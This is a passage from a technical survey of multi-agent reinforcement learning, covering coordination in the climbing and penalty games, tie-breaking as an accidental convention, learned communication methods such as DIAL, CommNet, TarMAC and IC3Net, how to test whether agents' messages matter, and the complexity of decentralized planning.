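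An agent's beliefs about its partner break the tie between A and C. If it thinks its partner plays A 60% of the time and C 40%, its expected value is 2 for A and −2 for C. The combined rule scores A at 6 and C at 4, so the agent favours the action its partner plays more often. Optimism keeps both agents away from the safe action B, and their shared history helps them settle on A or C.

These experiments were preliminary, and the right amount of optimism depends on the game. In the climbing game with ρ = 0.5, if agent 2 expects random play, it scores C at 4.83 and A at 2.33. Both agents favour A from the start only if ρ is above 2/3.

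### Optimism without joint values

Researchers later found several ways to steer independent learners towards the best equilibrium, although Claus and Boutilier had thought that little could be done. In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an independent learner raises its estimate of an action's value after a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game, the learner's estimate for action A soon reaches 11, although it never sees what its partner did.

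Wei and Luke ran seven methods 10,000 times each on the climbing game. Ordinary independent Q-learning found the best joint action in 1,661 runs, and distributed Q-learning found it in all 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) introduced a method that found it in 9,956. The method gives each action a bonus based on the highest reward the action has brought and how often that reward came up.

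So independent learners can solve the climbing game too, at least when each joint action always gives the same reward. Optimism is less reliable when rewards are noisy. In one noisy version, A,A gives a reward of 10 or 12 and B,B gives 14 or 0, with equal probability in each case. The averages are still 11 and 7, but the highest reward comes from B. Distributed Q-learning succeeded in only 3,874 of 10,000 runs of this game.

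A joint action learner can remove the noise by averaging the rewards for each joint action before looking for the highest value. It can therefore distinguish a low reward caused by bad luck from one caused by a partner's mismatched action, whereas an independent learner observes only that A brought a low reward. Agents can also solve this problem without joint values. Wei and Luke's method, which ignores most bad results early in training and takes them into account later, succeeded in 9,016 runs.

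Neural networks have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine deep learning methods on both games, in episodes of 25 rounds. In the climbing game, a team earns 275 by always playing A,A and 175 by always playing B,B. Six of the nine methods averaged 175 over five training runs. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195, which is what a team would get by earning 275 in one run and 175 in the other four. In the penalty game, all nine methods earned the full 250 when there was no penalty, but only about 50, or 2 per round, when *k* was −25 or lower.

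Two of the nine, MADDPG and COMA, learn values for joint actions. They use these values during training to improve each agent's separate policy, and the agents then act on those policies alone. In the climbing game, MADDPG averaged 170 and COMA averaged 185. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO, another of the nine, earned the full 275 in that game, and 250 at every penalty tested. MAPPO learns values for states, not for joint actions. In these small games, optimism mattered more than learning joint values.

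### Having joint values and acting on them

Suppose two agents know every payoff in the climbing game exactly. Their reward still depends on the rule they use to choose:

| How each agent chooses | Where the team ends up | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the partner's actions, giving each equal weight | C,C | 5 |
| Average over the partner's actions, with beliefs that follow its past play | B,B | 7 |
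| Find the best joint action and play its own part | A,A | 11 |

A central learner normally uses the last rule. Two separate agents can also use it if they hold the same values and only one joint action is best.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these rules in a task that lasts many steps. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, and all four agents learn. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay put. A predator earns 100 for each capture it takes part in and loses 5 at every step. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The experiment covered equal speeds, faster predators and faster prey, each with limited and unlimited stamina, for six settings in all.

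The main comparison involved three methods:

- In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps five values per state and learns from its own reward.
- In central Q-learning, each team keeps one table with 25 values per state, one for each joint action, and learns from the team's summed reward. To act, each agent averages the table over its partner's five actions with equal weight, then takes the action with the highest average.
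- In joint-execution central Q-learning, the table and the updates are the same, but both agents carry out the best joint action. Only predators used this method, always against prey that used central Q-learning with averaging.

Every team trained for 200,000 episodes on either a 5×5 or an 8×8 grid. Each main condition had 10 runs (seeds) with different obstacle layouts and random numbers.

With averaging, central Q-learning, which uses the joint table, did worse than independent Q-learning on both grids, as predator and as prey. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Central predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make their two captures, and central prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

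Part of this drop in performance may come from the summed reward, which makes it harder for an agent to tell whether its own action helped. To test this, Atif and colleagues trained independent learners on the same team reward, using one method for both predators and prey. On the small grid at equal speed, sharing the reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3. On the large grid, the joint table made no measurable difference in five of the six settings.

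Acting on the best joint action changed the result in one case. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, capture time fell 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7, and the reduction held in all 10 seeds. The two predators also captured more as a pair than expected from each one's results with a random partner. However, they did not arrive at captures together more often than random predators did, so they did not meet the study's full definition of coordination.

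In the other small-grid settings, joint execution helped little or not at all. With faster predators and limited stamina, it slowed capture by 5.7 steps. In every setting and seed on the large grid, it was 6 to 15% slower than averaging.

### A best joint action that nobody has tried

The likely reason for the difference between the grids is experience, although Atif and colleagues did not test this directly:

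| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | about 280,000 | 11.3 million |
| Share of single actions that independent predators tried | 67–83% | 34–43% |
| Share of joint actions that central predators tried | 18–27% | 7–9% |
| Share of visits in which joint-execution predators had never tried their best-rated joint action | 14–27% | 80–94% |

A joint action can have the highest value in the table even though the team has never tried it. All values start at zero, and most rewards are negative because every step carries a penalty of 5. The value of an action that the predators try without success therefore drops below that of an untried action. Independent predators can try all their actions in a state within five visits, but a central team needs at least 25. On the large grid, the agents reached about half the states, and about half of those only once.

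The team could fill only a small part of the large table, which has about 283 million entries for 11.3 million states and 25 joint actions. Even if all 200,000 episodes lasted the full 200 steps, the team would take 40 million joint actions, enough to try at most 14% of the entries once. Choosing the best joint action therefore usually meant trying something new. Exploring as a team also slowed the predators. Against faster prey, joint execution was somewhat faster than averaging once the predators stopped making random moves, though they still did not coordinate.

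Neural networks can share experience between similar states, but they can still have too little of it. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, in a larger climbing game, a network with an output for every joint action failed to learn the values in the available training time.

### Tie-breaking as an accidental convention

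Untried actions all have a value of zero, so they also tie, and programmers often leave the tie-breaking to a default. The usual code for independent Q-learning takes the first action in the list, while the central Q-learning code picks one at random, and on the large grid this difference determined which method appeared to perform better.

The table shows how much longer episodes lasted on the 8×8 grid when both teams used central Q-learning than when both used independent Q-learning. A positive number means that central Q-learning took longer:

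| Setting | Usual code | Both break ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

The sign reverses in four of the six settings. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most of the actions they rated best, changing the tie-breaking rule shifted capture times by at most 2 steps.

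When both teams use the same method, an episode can be short because the predators are good or because the prey are bad. On the large grid, central Q-learning harmed the prey more than the predators in five of the six settings, the same five in which its episodes were shorter. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that central Q-learning produced better predators.

The default action was the first in the list, a move to the right. Agents that shared this default tended to move the same way, which was a convention nobody intended. It made their moves look coordinated, and one measure of how strongly each predator's move depended on the other's rose in all 12 combinations of method and setting. But the predators did not catch prey together more often than predators moving at random, and they gained nothing from hunting as a pair.

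A tie rule can also be a useful convention if the designer chooses it deliberately, like the alphabetical rule for the matching game, but it fails when a partner uses a different rule. Wei and Luke likewise point out that agents in distributed Q-learning break ties by repeating their last choice, which works only if all of them use the same method.

Atif and colleagues expect exact ties to be rare with neural networks, so this error may not occur in larger systems. They also studied only two agents per team, on two small grids, with all values starting at zero. Most importantly, one predator can capture prey alone, so their task never requires teamwork. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks like the climbing game, in which neither agent can reach the best outcome without the other. The researchers wrote a version of their task that needs two predators for each capture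 but did not run it.

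## How agents learn to communicate

Under partial observability, even agents that know the value of every joint action may need messages to learn the team's situation. For a long time, designers wrote these messages by hand. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, give the example of robot soccer players that broadcast their position and how close they are to the ball. Since 2016, researchers have increasingly let neural networks learn what to send and how to act at the same time.

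### What a message can contain

Messages differ in what they are about:

- What the agent sees, such as the position of a prey or the agent's whole observation.
- What it intends to do, such as its next action or a planned route. Agents may also exchange provisional choices and revise them before acting.
- What it has learned, such as its policy, its beliefs about the state or its value estimates. Max-plus messages, which neighbours on a coordination graph exchange, belong here.
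- An uninterpreted vector, which is a list of numbers that the sender's network produces. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, and training may mix observations, intentions and estimates in the same list.

Most learned messages are vectors that summarize what the sender already knows. *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) classifies 41 models and finds only four whose messages include intentions or predictions. One of the four is NeurComm, whose messages mix the agent's local state, its action probabilities and its beliefs, according to an earlier version of the survey, *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022).

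Messages that contain more information are not always better. An agent that sends its raw observations leaves nothing out, but the receiver has to learn which parts matter. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that sent raw observations did worse than all the variants that sent messages in language, which are much more compressed.

Leaving context out of messages can also lower agents' scores. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) studied agents built on the language model Qwen3-8B answering questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. A full message had three parts: its purpose (what the sender was providing or requesting), the evidence the sender had seen, and the sender's result. Agents scored 69.9 out of 100 with full messages, 64.9 without the purpose, 65.2 without the evidence, and 64.3 with the result alone. Sending only the result also increased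 the total number of tokens in the exchange by 12.9%.

### Who speaks to whom, and at what cost

If every agent sends a message to every other, *n* agents send n(n − 1) messages per round. Ten agents send 90. Other arrangements grow more slowly:

| Arrangement | Messages per round | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other | n(n − 1) | 90 | 9,900 |
| Every agent to three neighbours | 3n | 30 | 300 |
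| Every agent to a central relay, which replies to each | 2n | 20 | 200 |
| One speaker to all the others | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |

Even with full broadcast, where every agent sends a message to every other agent, the number of messages grows far more slowly than the number of joint actions. Going from 10 to 20 agents raises the number of messages only from 90 to 380. On a shared radio channel, 10 agents can deliver all 90 messages in ten transmissions, but each agent still has to process nine messages.

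The total traffic also depends on the size of each message and the number of rounds before each action. One round of the 90 messages takes 90 bits if each message is a single bit, and 138,240 bits if each is a vector of 48 numbers stored in 32 bits apiece.

Of the 41 models that Zhu and colleagues classify, 17 connect all agents and 13 limit the links by a fixed rule, such as distance. Each agent learns when to communicate in seven models, and a shared policy decides for the whole team in the other four. Twenty-three of the 41 models put no explicit limit on the resources the channel uses or on its reliability.

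A designer can put the cost into the objective. In the model of Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, every time step has two parts. The agents first choose what to share and pay a cost κ that depends on it, and then they choose their actions and receive a reward *r*. Over H steps they maximize the expected value of

(r₁ − κ₁) + (r₂ − κ₂) + … + (r_H − κ_H)

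Liu and colleagues show that finding the best combination of messages and actions is intractable in general. They give algorithms with much better guarantees for some cases in which the flow of information is restricted. Roughly, the restriction is that an agent whose observations depend on another's action must also know what the other knew when it acted. The methods below have no such guarantees and are supported by experiments instead.

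### Learning a code together

The most direct way to learn a code is to treat each message as an action with its own Q-value. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. An agent picks its action and its message separately, which keeps the network small. With 5 actions and 16 possible messages, the network needs 21 outputs instead of the 80 required to value every action-message pair.

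Trial and error works poorly here because a message is worthless until the receiver understands it. If the sender tries a useful signal and the receiver ignores it, the team gains nothing and the sender learns to avoid the signal. Foerster and colleagues show the problem in a small game. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends one bit to agent 2. Agent 2 sees its own random bit s₂ and then picks action 1 or 2, written a₂. The reward is

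r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

The reward is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, so agent 2 can always earn 1 if it knows s₁. But until agent 2 responds to the message in the right way, either message earns 1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0, so agent 1 has no reason to base its message on what it sees.

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), lets the receiver's errors train the sender. A neural network learns by working out how a small change in each of its weights would change its error, then adjusting the weights to make the error smaller. These rates of change make up the gradient. DIAL extends the calculation across the channel:

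1. Agent 1's network produces a message *m*, which during training is an ordinary number, not a bit.
2. Agent 2's network takes *m* as an input at the next step and estimates the value Q of its action.
3. The training algorithm compares Q with a target *y*, the fresh estimate from Q-learning. The error is (y − Q)².
4. The chain rule gives the effect of any weight θ in agent 1's network on agent 2's error: −2(y − Q) · ∂Q/∂m · ∂m/∂θ.
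5. The algorithm adjusts agent 1's weights to reduce that error.

Suppose agent 2's estimate is Q = 1 + 4m, the message m is 0.5 and the target is 5. The estimate is then 3, the squared error is 4, and the gradient with respect to the message is −2 × 2 × 4 = −16. A slightly higher message would reduce the error, so agent 1 learns which way to change its message from a single example. In the game with two bits, the gradient depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so the good and bad outcomes no longer cancel out.

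If the real channel carries only bits, DIAL's numerical messages must be converted to bits after training. To prepare for this, DIAL adds random noise to each message *m* during training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. During execution, it sends 1 if *m* is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Noise can easily flip the meaning of a message near 0, so the sender learns to use numbers well above or below 0, and little is lost in the conversion. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

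Both methods, RIAL and DIAL, were tested on a riddle in which a warden takes prisoners, one at a time and at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room. They can communicate only through the switch, which holds one bit. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, each prisoner has 4 to the power 88,572 possible policies. In that case, RIAL outperformed agents without messages only when its agents shared a network, and DIAL with a shared network did best. In another task, two agents exchanged one bit per step, and then each had to name the handwritten digit that the other saw. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

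DIAL needs access to both agents' networks during training, so it suits a team that one designer trains together. Agents that learn separately need a method closer to RIAL.

### Combining many messages

An agent in a large team receives many messages at once, and their number may change as agents come and go. CommNet, the model that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced, averages them:

1. Each agent *j* turns its observation into a hidden state hⱼ, a list of numbers that summarizes what it knows.
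2. A network *f* combines the hidden state with the incoming message cⱼ, which is zero at the start: hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ).
3. Each agent then receives the average of the other agents' new hidden states. With J agents, cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hᵢ, where the sum runs over every agent *i* except *j*.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds. Each then turns its hidden state into action probabilities and draws its own action.

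As in DIAL, gradients pass through the messages during training. All agents use the same network, and messages from any number of senders can be averaged in any order, so the team can change size while it operates.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a game with five levers. Each round uses five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers they pull. Each agent knows only its own identity. After reinforcement learning, CommNet teams pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without messages. Random choice would reach 67%, so the agents without messages were a weak comparison, but CommNet still did much better than random choice.

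Another test was a simulated road junction, where each car sees only the squares around it and must accelerate or brake. A trial fails if any cars collide. With the best type of network, letting the cars exchange messages cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. On a harder map with four junctions, the rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%, and results varied by about six percentage points between training runs.

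Averaging discards who sent what. If three agents have hidden states of 2, 5 and 8, the agent with 5 receives an average of 5, just as it would if both of the others also had 5. TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It uses attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each of its inputs:

1. Each sender *i* broadcasts a signature kᵢ, which indicates whom the message is relevant to, and a value vᵢ, which is the content.
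2. Each receiver *j* produces a query qⱼ, which indicates what it needs to know.
3. The receiver scores each message by how well query and signature match: sⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d, where *d* is the length of the signature.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: αⱼᵢ = e^(sⱼᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼₗ), where the sum runs over all senders *l*.
5. Its combined message is the weighted sum cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ.

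Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are 2, 5 and 8, the combined message is about 3.3, compared with a plain average of 5. The agents can also exchange several rounds of messages before acting, with new signatures and queries each round.

Das and colleagues ran their own version of the hard traffic task:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No messages | 74.1% |
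| CommNet | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 97.1% |

Adding a second round of communication helped much more than sending longer messages, but further rounds brought no additional gain. A value with a single number did almost as well as one with 64 numbers.

Attention helps most when agents need different information. In one of Das and colleagues' tasks, four agents search an image for coloured shapes. When all four looked for red, attention and plain averaging both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When their targets differed, attention succeeded 85.8% of the time, averaging 82.4%, and agents without messages 69.1%.

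Like MADDPG and COMA, TarMAC learns values for joint actions and uses them only during training. Its results therefore don't show how well communication works without these values.

### Deciding when to speak

CommNet and TarMAC agents send a message at every step, whether or not they have anything useful to report. IC3Net, from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate to CommNet. From its hidden state, each agent computes a gate gᵢ of 1 (speak) or 0 (stay silent), which takes effect at the next step. The message to agent *j* becomes

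cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) · C · Σ gᵢ hᵢ

where C is a matrix of learned weights and the sum again leaves out agent *j*. A gate that is either open or closed has no useful gradient, so the agents learn it by trial and error: training makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it.

Singh and colleagues also gave each agent its own reward, which lets the method handle agents with conflicting interests. When predators in a chase had to share the reward for reaching a prey, they learned to send messages during the search and to stop once they had reached it. A prey with access to the same channel learned not to send messages.

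When all predators gained from each other's success, their gates stayed open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, which speeds up training. They did this in their traffic experiments, where IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of runs on the medium map and CommNet in 54.3%. Because the gate was fixed, that improvement comes from the individual rewards rather than from learned gating. A team with a shared goal and no penalty for sending messages has little reason to learn to withhold them. A gate becomes useful when messages carry a penalty, as in Liu and colleagues' model, or when irrelevant messages confuse the receiver.

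*When to Communicate* (2026) objects that IC3Net's gate learns from reward alone, with no explicit measure of uncertainty or disagreement. It proposes basing the decision to communicate on how far the agents' beliefs differ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). This is zero when the probability distributions *p* and *q* are identical and grows as they differ. If one agent is 90% sure that the prey is on the left and its partner thinks either side equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. If both are 90% sure it is on the left, the divergence is 0 and a message about the prey would add little.

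*MUTE* (2026) starts with agents that already communicate and trains them to drop needless messages. A separate network estimates how much each message adds, given all the other messages. Also giving this network the state of the environment did not generally help. In one task, the version without the state learned faster and ended with far fewer messages, possibly because the messages already describe the relevant parts of the state.

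### Passing messages along a graph

Agents can also save messages by sending them only to neighbours. The permitted links form a communication graph, with agents as nodes. Its edges show who can send to whom, whereas the edges of a coordination graph show whose actions must be valued together. Sukhbaatar and colleagues included a version of this in CommNet. If N(j) is the set of agents within range of agent *j*, the message becomes

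cⱼ = (1/|N(j)|) Σ hᵢ, summed over the agents *i* in N(j)

After one round, each agent has received messages from its neighbours. In the next round, the neighbours' hidden states also reflect the messages they received, so information travels one link further. On the hard road map, cars that communicated only with nearby cars failed in 21.1% of runs, and cars that broadcast to all the others failed in 22.5%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

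A sparse communication graph doesn't save messages if agents need information from far away. Ten agents in a line have nine links and send 18 messages per round, a fifth of the 90 that full broadcast takes. But information from one end needs nine rounds and 162 messages to reach the other, while full broadcast delivers it in one round. Each relay also mixes the information with other information it carries. Local communication therefore suits tasks in which distant agents rarely affect each other.

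Designers can fix the communication graph in advance, base it on distance or have the agents learn it. Attention works well with graphs because an agent can use it to weight the messages from its neighbours. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network combines the agents' separate values into one value for the team during training. This network also receives the graph of messages that got through a simulated wireless channel. Adding the graph improved performance on both tasks in the comparison, with everything else the same.

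### Recent work on messages

CommNet, DIAL, TarMAC and IC3Net date from 2016 to 2018, and later methods mostly combine and refine their ideas. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviews 29 publications, most from the past decade, and finds that attention and graphs are the most common approaches. Other methods assign agents roles or arrange them in a hierarchy, so they communicate mainly within their group. Wittner concludes that no approach is best for every problem. Full broadcast scales badly, attention requires a score for every pair of agents, and sparse graphs delay information from distant agents. The review gives no combined numbers to support these comparisons, and it lists only 22 references, so readers cannot identify all 29 publications.

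Wittner also criticizes how researchers evaluate these methods. Most studies report reward or learning speed, but few measure bandwidth, memory and running time in a comparable way. Most also assume that messages arrive instantly and intact.

Some recent methods change how agents learn their messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to keep messages compact. In one StarCraft battle, the numbers in the messages stayed between about −4 and 4 with the term, compared with −10 and 10 without it. The messages were also less ambiguous, as measured by entropy.

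*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains messages without reward, which avoids the problem that made RIAL fail. Its agents learn to send whatever helps them jointly infer the state of the environment. In a cooperative test, two agents received a reward of 1 if both chose the correct answer at the same time and -0.1 otherwise. Agents with these messages learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents that treated messages as actions.

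### Communicating through actions

Agents without a communication channel can still inform each other through their actions. Ants do this by leaving scent trails, and a robot might turn early to show which way it is going. Such signals need no bandwidth, but they are often ambiguous because the same action must also serve the task. Wittner notes that these methods often perform worse than explicit messages.

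An agent can signal without losing any reward if several actions are equally good. If it has two equally good actions at each of ten steps, its choices can carry up to ten bits. Schroeder de Witt (2021), in *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method based on this idea. The sender first learns a policy that earns a high reward while leaving its choices as random as possible. A coding step then replaces the randomness with a message. It assigns possible messages to sequences of actions so that the sender still uses each action about as often as the policy requires. The receiver knows the policy and sees the actions, so it can work out the message. This method conveyed much more information than codes learned by training the sender and receiver together, but it requires the receiver to see everything the sender does.

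Another option is to use a communication channel only during training. Wittner describes a method by Li and colleagues called tacit communication. The agents first learn to cooperate with explicit messages, and training then gradually removes the channel. By the end they coordinate through the environment alone and perform comparably to agents that still exchange messages. This works only if the agents' paths affect each other to some extent, since otherwise they cannot pick up each other's signals.

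### Testing whether messages matter

A team of agents may perform well without using its communication channel. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does. Positive listening means that the messages an agent receives change its behaviour. Most measures in use at the time tested only for signalling.

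One of these measures, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum covers all pairs of action and message. It is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action. With two actions, its maximum is 0.69, which it reaches when the message reveals the action completely.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with two actions each and new random payoffs every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. Speaker consistency was 0.202, clearly above the level for random messages, and one agent seemed to announce its next action. The researchers then repeated the training with changes that should have destroyed any useful code:

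| Training condition | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Receiver gets a random message instead of the real one | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The messages matched the sender's actions almost as well when nobody could receive them, because the network produced both messages and actions from the same internal layers. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output reflected that action.

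To test whether agents listened, Lowe and colleagues changed the message while keeping the receiver's situation the same, then measured how much the receiver's action probabilities changed. The message had almost no effect in 89.3% of 1,000 test games with two actions, and in 99.9% with eight actions. The agents could already predict each other's actions from the payoffs, so the messages added no new information. The experiment shows that signalling alone is poor evidence of communication. It doesn't suggest that messages usually go unused, because the two agents, unlike members of a team, had different payoffs, and there was no hidden information to share.

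When measuring whether messages affect the receiver's actions, it is important to keep the receiver's situation fixed. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 always gives the best reply. If the payoffs change at random between games, each of agent 2's actions is the best reply to a given announcement equally often. Across all games, agent 2's actions then look unrelated to the messages, even though it responds to every message.

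The most direct way to test whether messages help is to remove them and see whether the team does worse. Results differ widely between tasks. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), replacing every message with 0 lowered a trained team's success rate from 89.4% to 88.6% on a small grid that the agents could see in full. When they could see only part of the grid, the rate fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The messages made little difference in either case, with a relative loss of about 1% under full observability and 5% under partial observability.

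*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested agents that each controlled some of a simulated robot's joints. The agents trained with messages inside a learned model of the environment but acted without messages. The reward did not drop on one four-legged robot, but it fell from 2,527 to 982 on a running robot called HalfCheetah.

A large drop still doesn't prove that the task requires communication. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail because its input is unlike its training data, even if the messages never contained useful information. A string of zeros may be such an input. Swapping in real messages from other episodes avoids much of this problem, because the receiver still gets familiar input, but with content that no longer fits the situation. Training a second team without a channel instead tests whether agents could have learned to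 manage without messages. The 2026 robot study did not include such a team and lists this among its limitations.

Comparing a team trained with a communication method to one trained without it can overstate the benefit of communication, because the method may also change what the agents learn about the task. In the 2025 study of language messages, agents that learned to describe their observations in words performed better even when they sent no messages, so part of the method's benefit came from the extra training.

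## What communication can and cannot replace

A team may lack information about the state, agreement on one of several good joint actions, or knowledge of which joint actions are good. Most messages supply only information about the state. Whether communication can replace joint action modelling therefore depends on what the team lacks.

### How free messages make planning easier

The strongest theoretical case for communication comes from planning, in which the designer already knows how the environment works and only has to compute the best policy. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by the time or memory that the worst cases need:

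- **P:** a computer can solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of its description.
- **PSPACE:** a polynomial amount of memory is enough, though the computation may take exponential time.
- **NEXP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but the solution may be exponentially long, and finding it may take far longer.

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Planning for a single agent is P-complete if the agent sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) proved that planning for two or more agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, and the worst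 cases probably take doubly exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of square tiles can cover a large grid under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. In the task, the environment picks two grid squares at random and shows each agent only one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit.

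An agent must have an answer for every square, without knowing which square its partner sees. The team can therefore avoid all losses only if both policies contain the same complete, correct tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the environment reveals the two positions in 40 steps, but each policy must cover more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together, and they could pick a different pair next time.

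*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) shows how much messages reduce this difficulty. In its model, agents exchange messages before each action, and every message arrives instantly and intact. If sending messages carries no penalty, an agent can do no better than send its whole observation, because its teammates can work out from that anything another message would have told them. All agents then share one history, as if they were a single agent. The table gives the complexity class for which planning is complete in each case. One of these classes is NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

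| What the agents see | No messages, or messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations leave part of the state hidden | NEXP | PSPACE |
| The agents see nothing | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference when every agent sees everything or nothing, because the agents then have nothing to report. If sending messages carries a penalty, the worst-case complexity of planning remains NEXP, since the penalty may be too high for the team ever to communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) report the same result in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* and find that even approximating the best plan remains just as hard. Liu and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard if agents may use their private observations to decide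 what to share, even when their combined observations reveal a good deal about the state.

Communication reduces the planner's work because, without it, the action an agent takes after a given history must suit every history its partner may have had. The planner cannot choose these actions one at a time, so a simple search compares whole joint policies. For two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, there are 16,384 joint policies over three steps and more than four billion billion over five.

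With free messages, the planner can choose a joint action separately for each shared history. The pair has four joint actions and four joint observations, which gives 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 shared histories over three steps. Evaluating every joint action at each history takes 1,092 evaluations over three steps and 279,620 over five. The planner can follow one branch of the tree of histories at a time, so it needs little memory.

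*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state (a single estimate of the state that the whole team shares). The paper calls this result the formal justification for systems that create common knowledge through communication.

### One agent with every joint action

This justification covers information but not the choice of a joint action. Pynadath and Tambe prove the PSPACE result by replacing the team with a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses among all the joint actions. For a team of ten members with five actions each, that agent chooses among 9,765,625 joint actions.

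The complexity classes do not reflect this growth because they measure effort against the size of the problem's description, which lists a probability for every combination of state, joint action and next state. With 100 states and the same ten agents, the description contains about 98 billion probabilities. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of this table still takes exponential time in the number of agents. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, raise this objection to treating a communicating team as one agent. The number of joint observations also grows with the number of agents, and ten agents with two possible observations each have 1,024 possible joint observations at every step.

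Free messages therefore remove the growth that comes from separate histories but not the growth from combining actions. If one agent reports an obstacle, the whole team knows where it is, but the team must still find out which combination of moves gets everyone around it. The climbing game shows the same limit on a small scale. It has only one state, so agents have no observations to share, yet ordinary independent learners usually miss the best joint action.

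Agents can also use messages to pass on the results of joint planning. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents with limited communication share suggested actions based on a policy for a team that shares everything. This reduces communication during execution, but a planner must first compute that policy over joint actions.

### Choices that work separately but not together

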